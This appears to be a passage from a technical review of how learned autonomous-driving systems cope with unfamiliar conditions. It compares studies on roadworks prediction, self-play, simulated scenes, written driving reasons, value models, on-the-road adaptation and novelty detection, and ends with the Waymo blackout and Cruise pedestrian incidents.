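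The BF++ versions had 45 and 47 collisions, compared with 71 for SimLingo, but SimLingo completed slightly more routes successfully. The rule, which SimLingo did not have, may explain much of the difference in collisions. With 20 m clear ahead, such a rule allows a speed of about 8.2 m/s. A car can brake at almost 2 m/s² on packed snow with μ = 0.2, so the rule would come close to working there without any recordings of snow.

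Predicting human drivers' behavior more accurately does not always make a learned agent drive better. Zhang, Ergan and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Road Construction Zones*, recorded 33 people driving through simulated roadworks and trained a network to predict each car's path over the next five seconds. Its average error, measured on the closest of six predictions, was 7.18% lower than that of the best earlier method. The test used new drivers but the same types of work zone and weather as the training data.

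Removing information about the work zone and its workers raised the average error by 7.54%, while removing the driver's last two seconds of steering and pedal use raised it by 17.20%. Recent actions predict the next action very well, which is how the copycat problem arises. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in a fully driverless car these inputs could come from the car's own controller. The network would then base its next action partly on its own mistakes, and how much this would worsen its driving can't be measured from their recorded drives.

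### Self-play and generated scenes

Recordings of human driving contain few crashes or recoveries, but an agent can experience many more of both in simulation. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained without human driving data, over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres on roads shared with copies of itself. On three benchmarks built by other groups (CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax), it outperformed policies designed for those benchmarks. In its own simulator, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

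The self-play result is good evidence that enough practice can carry over to unfamiliar roads and traffic without anyone writing down a causal model. But self-play is a huge programme of interventions, in which the policy brakes late, crashes and learns what late braking causes, so the result does not show that causal knowledge is unnecessary. The policy also received road layouts and the positions of other road users instead of camera images, so the trial left out the difficulty of seeing a road under snow. Rowe and colleagues' camera-based student has to deal with that difficulty.

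Developers can also generate scenes that are missing from their driving data. *The Waymo World Model* (2026) describes a system, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that produces matching camera and laser-scanner data for events Waymo's cars rarely or never meet, such as a tornado or snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo has not published a comparison of its driver trained with and without these scenes. If Waymo trains on generated snow, real snow is no longer an entirely new condition, and a test on real snow would measure how realistic the generated snow was, including whether cars slid on it.

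Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026), in *WorkIng*, did measure the effect of adding simulated scenes to real ones. They recorded 32 km of driving through one motorway construction site and built simulated roadworks that followed six sets of international traffic standards. They trained two planners on real recordings, simulated ones or both, and tested them on real recordings. These are the daytime results for one planner, UniAD:

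| Training data | Average error in planned position | Plans that led to a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.74 m | 2.14% |
| Simulated | 7.57 m | 6.98% |
| Both | 0.66 m | 1.17% |

Adding simulated scenes reduced the collision rate by 18 to 45% across both planners, by day and at night. All the real recordings came from the same 6 to 7 km corridor, driven in both directions. The developers kept each short stretch of recording entirely in either training or testing, but the same site, barriers and yellow lines appeared in both. The simulated scenes therefore improved driving at a site that was already in the planner's training data. The simulation-only result, which is the closest the trial comes to testing a new site, is very poor.

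In daytime tests on a construction site, ordinary driving data was a poor substitute for data from the site itself. A laser-based object detector trained on general road recordings scored 55.8 out of 100, against 79.4 for one trained on the site data. Training on both gave 79.7. At night, adding the general recordings helped more, raising the score from 81.6 to 85.5.

### Written reasons for driving decisions

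Several developers now train driving models to write down their reasons before acting. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced "chain of causation" labels, made by human annotators and automatic labelling, that link each driving decision to the things in the scene that led to it. The model first learned to imitate these labels. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for good reasoning, as judged by a larger model, for actions that matched its reasoning, and for the quality of its planned path. NVIDIA reports that the model planned up to 12% better on difficult cases than a version trained only on paths.

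Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorkDrive*, adapted these labels to roadworks, using the ROADWork recordings. Their starting point was the observation that general vision-language models can detect cones but tend to base their reasoning on more familiar things, such as traffic lights. They made each label in four steps:

1. Vision programs list the objects in the scene, with rough positions and distances. A language model then looks at images from before and after the decision and picks what the driver did from 28 options, such as slowing down or merging left.
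2. The language model picks the causes. It sees only images up to the moment of the decision, so that it cannot work backwards from what happened next.
3. Without any images, it combines the two into a sentence of the form "decision because causes".
4. Another model grades the result, and only labels that score at least 8 out of 10 go into the training set.

The second step is less strict than it looks, because the language model also receives the object list, which sorts objects by whether they lie along the path the driver later took and so reveals part of the outcome. The list could also mislead the model. Drivers normally steer around obstacles, so the real cause of a swerve may lie outside that path.

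After training on the labels, the model was trained further by generating several answers to each scene. The reward depended on whether the stated steering intention matched the planned path. An exact match earned 1, the right direction with the wrong sharpness earned 0.5, and anything else earned 0. The reward did not measure whether the path was accurate or the stated reason was true, so an answer that gave imaginary cones as the reason for a left turn would still earn 1 if the planned path matched that turn.

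Jiang and colleagues compared the same 8-billion-parameter model at each stage. Errors are in image pixels, over a planned path of six seconds.

| Training | Average path error | Plans that hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| None on roadworks | 18.05 | 19.03% |
| Recorded paths | 12.10 | 14.66% |
| Paths and written reasons | 11.87 | 12.34% |
| Paths, reasons and steering intention | 11.01 | 11.49% |
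| The same, then reinforcement learning | 10.68 | 7.03% |

Training on recorded paths through roadworks accounts for most of the gain in path accuracy. It cut the error by about 6 pixels, and the later stages together cut it by another 1.4. Written reasons alone contributed 0.23 pixels. The later stages did more to reduce collisions. Recorded paths lowered the collision rate by 4.4 percentage points, and the later stages lowered it by a further 7.6, more than half of which came from reinforcement learning.

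Causal reasoning can't easily be credited with all of that later gain. Jiang and colleagues attribute a 9.0% reduction in path error to their roadworks reasoning, but most of it came when the model also had to name a steering direction, which describes the path rather than giving a reason for it. They did not train a version that named the direction without giving reasons. They also did not try labels that listed the same objects with no "because", or labels with the reasons shuffled between scenes. Either control would help separate the effect of causal explanations from that of extra hints from a larger model.

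One comparison does vary the content of the reasons. Labels written without the list of detected objects tended to be vague, such as "a construction zone ahead". After learning the reasons, models trained on those labels had a path error of 11.91, compared with 11.87 for models whose labels named particular objects. After all the stages, the errors were 11.08 with the vaguer labels and 10.68 with the more specific ones. So better reasons may help somewhat, but mainly once the model has to act consistently with them.

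All 18 cities were in both the training and test data, so WorkDrive's result is about new scenes in familiar cities. The evaluation compared plans with recordings. A more direct test of causal reasoning would be to remove the cones from an image and check whether the reason and the path both change.

### Learning from actions the driver did not take

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used causal structure in a different form, by teaching a driver to predict the results of its actions. They began with recorded scenes from Singapore, rebuilt in a photorealistic simulator. They bent, shortened or slightly randomised the paths a pretrained driver proposed, then simulated what would have happened if the car had followed the altered paths. They discarded runs that strayed too far from the recording, where the simulated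 images become unreliable.

They trained two additions on these examples and left the original driver unchanged. An adapter proposes corrections Δa to the driver's planned path a. A value model then predicts how each corrected path will turn out over the following seconds:

Q = w₁Q_route + w₂Q_lane + w₃Q_collision + w₄Q_speed

The terms cover progress along the route, distance from the lane, collisions and speed, and the weights w set how much each term counts. The car compares 20 corrected paths and follows the one with the highest Q.

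In 70 Boston scenes that were not among the simulated examples, UniAD's driving score rose from 22.2 to 60.9 out of 100. Two other drivers improved from 29.3 to 61.2 and from 41.9 to 57.0. Lin and colleagues also trained three new policies on the same simulated examples without a value model. Two scored about 35 in Boston, and the third, which received no camera images, scored 3.3. This is the best evidence among these trials that predicting consequences helps a driver beyond what it gains from the same examples alone.

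It is less clear how much of the gain concerns safety. UniAD still scored 60.9 with the value model but no adapter, so most of the gain came from choosing between paths. Removing the route term reduced the score to 5.1, but removing the collision term left it at 60.8. Most of the improvement in ordinary scenes therefore came from staying on course, and predicting collisions mattered mainly in ten further scenes where another road user behaved dangerously.

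Boston was new to the corrections but probably not to the original drivers, which had learned from nuScenes, a dataset that covers both Boston and Singapore. In the ordinary scenes, the other cars followed their recorded paths and could not react. The trial also did not vary road grip, and a value model that had seen only good grip would probably give a high score to a fast path through an icy bend.

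### Adapting during the drive

The methods described so far do all their learning before the car sets off. Fang and colleagues adjust the network while the car is driving, without labels. They change only a small set of scaling factors, about 0.01% of the network's parameters by the counts in their table, although they give 0.11% in the text. Each adjustment takes about 20 milliseconds on average.

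Two signals guide the changes. One is the network's uncertainty about what it sees. If q is the probability that it assigns to an object being present, the uncertainty is

−q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 0.5. Reducing it makes the network more decisive but could make it confidently wrong. The method therefore also compares where the network planned to be a moment ago with where the car is now, and it cancels any adjustment that widens this gap.

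Across six drivers, the method recovered on average 26.0% of the path accuracy lost to heavy artificial snow and eliminated 19.9% of the added collisions. In fog the figures were 57.6% and 23.3%. Snow had nearly doubled DiffusionDrive's error, and adaptation reduced it from 1.03 to 0.94 m. The 36.4% average for severe image noise somewhat overstates the typical recovery, because one driver had lost only about 2 cm of accuracy and regained nearly all of it. The other five recovered 24.7% on average.

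Most of these tests used recorded drives with a human at the wheel. The second signal, which compares the network's plan with the car's actual position, therefore gave the network a little information, continuously, about what a good driver did. The comparison doesn't provide this information when the network drives the car, because if it plans to leave the road and the car does so, the plan and the position match perfectly. Fang and colleagues show a closed-loop run in which the adapted driver avoided a collision that the original driver had, but one run isn't enough to tell how often this would happen.

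On ice, however, the same gap would be informative, because the car would slide away from its planned path. The model car with taped tyres used this kind of mismatch to update μ. Fang and colleagues' method would adjust the network's visual processing instead, which seems the wrong thing to change if the car has seen the road correctly.

*Prompt-Driven Domain Adaptation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving via In-Context RL* (Khurram, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to adapt a driving agent without changing the network's parameters. A language model receives a written description of the scene, along with its own earlier actions and the reward for each, and chooses whether to speed up, slow down, carry on or change lane. The paper reports safer driving in simulated bad weather than with other ways of prompting the model. But the description already mentions that the road is wet, so the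 model does not have to detect this. The model also assigns the rewards itself. In one example, it decided to accelerate in fog and rain and gave that action a reward of 0.76. If it misjudged the road's grip, it could keep rewarding its own mistakes until the car slid.

### Recognising the unfamiliar

A learned driver might be able to detect situations it cannot handle. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) tested this early on in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* They trained several copies of an imitation policy on the same recordings. The copies' predictions of which plans an expert would choose tend to agree on familiar roads and differ on unfamiliar ones. Their method, robust imitative planning, treats disagreement as a warning. It can score each plan by the lowest rating any copy gives it, then choose the plan with the highest score.

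Suppose four copies score two plans for a bend. Three of them give the faster plan a probability of 0.6 and the fourth gives it 0.05, while all four give the slower plan 0.3. The faster plan has the higher average, but the cautious method picks the slower one because its lowest score is higher. Filos and colleagues tested this method in CARLA on features missing from training, such as roundabouts and hills, and found that it recovered from some of the changes that made ordinary imitation fail. In another version, when the copies disagreed too much, an expert said what to do and the model learned from the answer, much as in DAgger.

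Copies of a learned driver trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake. If the recordings contain no snow, every copy may classify a snow-covered road as safe. A detector of unfamiliar images can also miss black ice or a child behind a van, because neither necessarily looks unusual, and it may react strongly to a harmless road dusted with salt.

More recent systems are meant to judge whether something unfamiliar matters. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) combined a fast detector with a slower language model. When the detector finds something unusual, the vehicle keeps several safe options open, such as continuing or stopping, while the language model determines which is needed. This is a sensible way to use a slow model, since a car at 15 m/s travels 30 m if the answer takes two seconds. It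 works only if the vehicle still has a safe option when the answer arrives.

False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. A detector that checks the scene every second and wrongly raises the alarm once in 10,000 checks would give 36 false alarms in 100 hours of driving. If the car meets one dangerous novelty in that time and the detector catches 90% of them, only about 2.4% of alarms are real. Easing off for a few seconds at each alarm would do little harm. Stopping every time would leave the car standing in traffic for no reason roughly once every three hours, and someone might drive into it.

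Asking for help can also cause problems, especially when many cars need it at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests led to delays, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Each request may have been reasonable, but a test of one car would not reveal the delays that arise when many cars meet the same unfamiliar condition together.

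Even a standard fallback, such as pulling over, can be the wrong action. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall report that November, the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but here choosing the safe action required detecting the person under the car.
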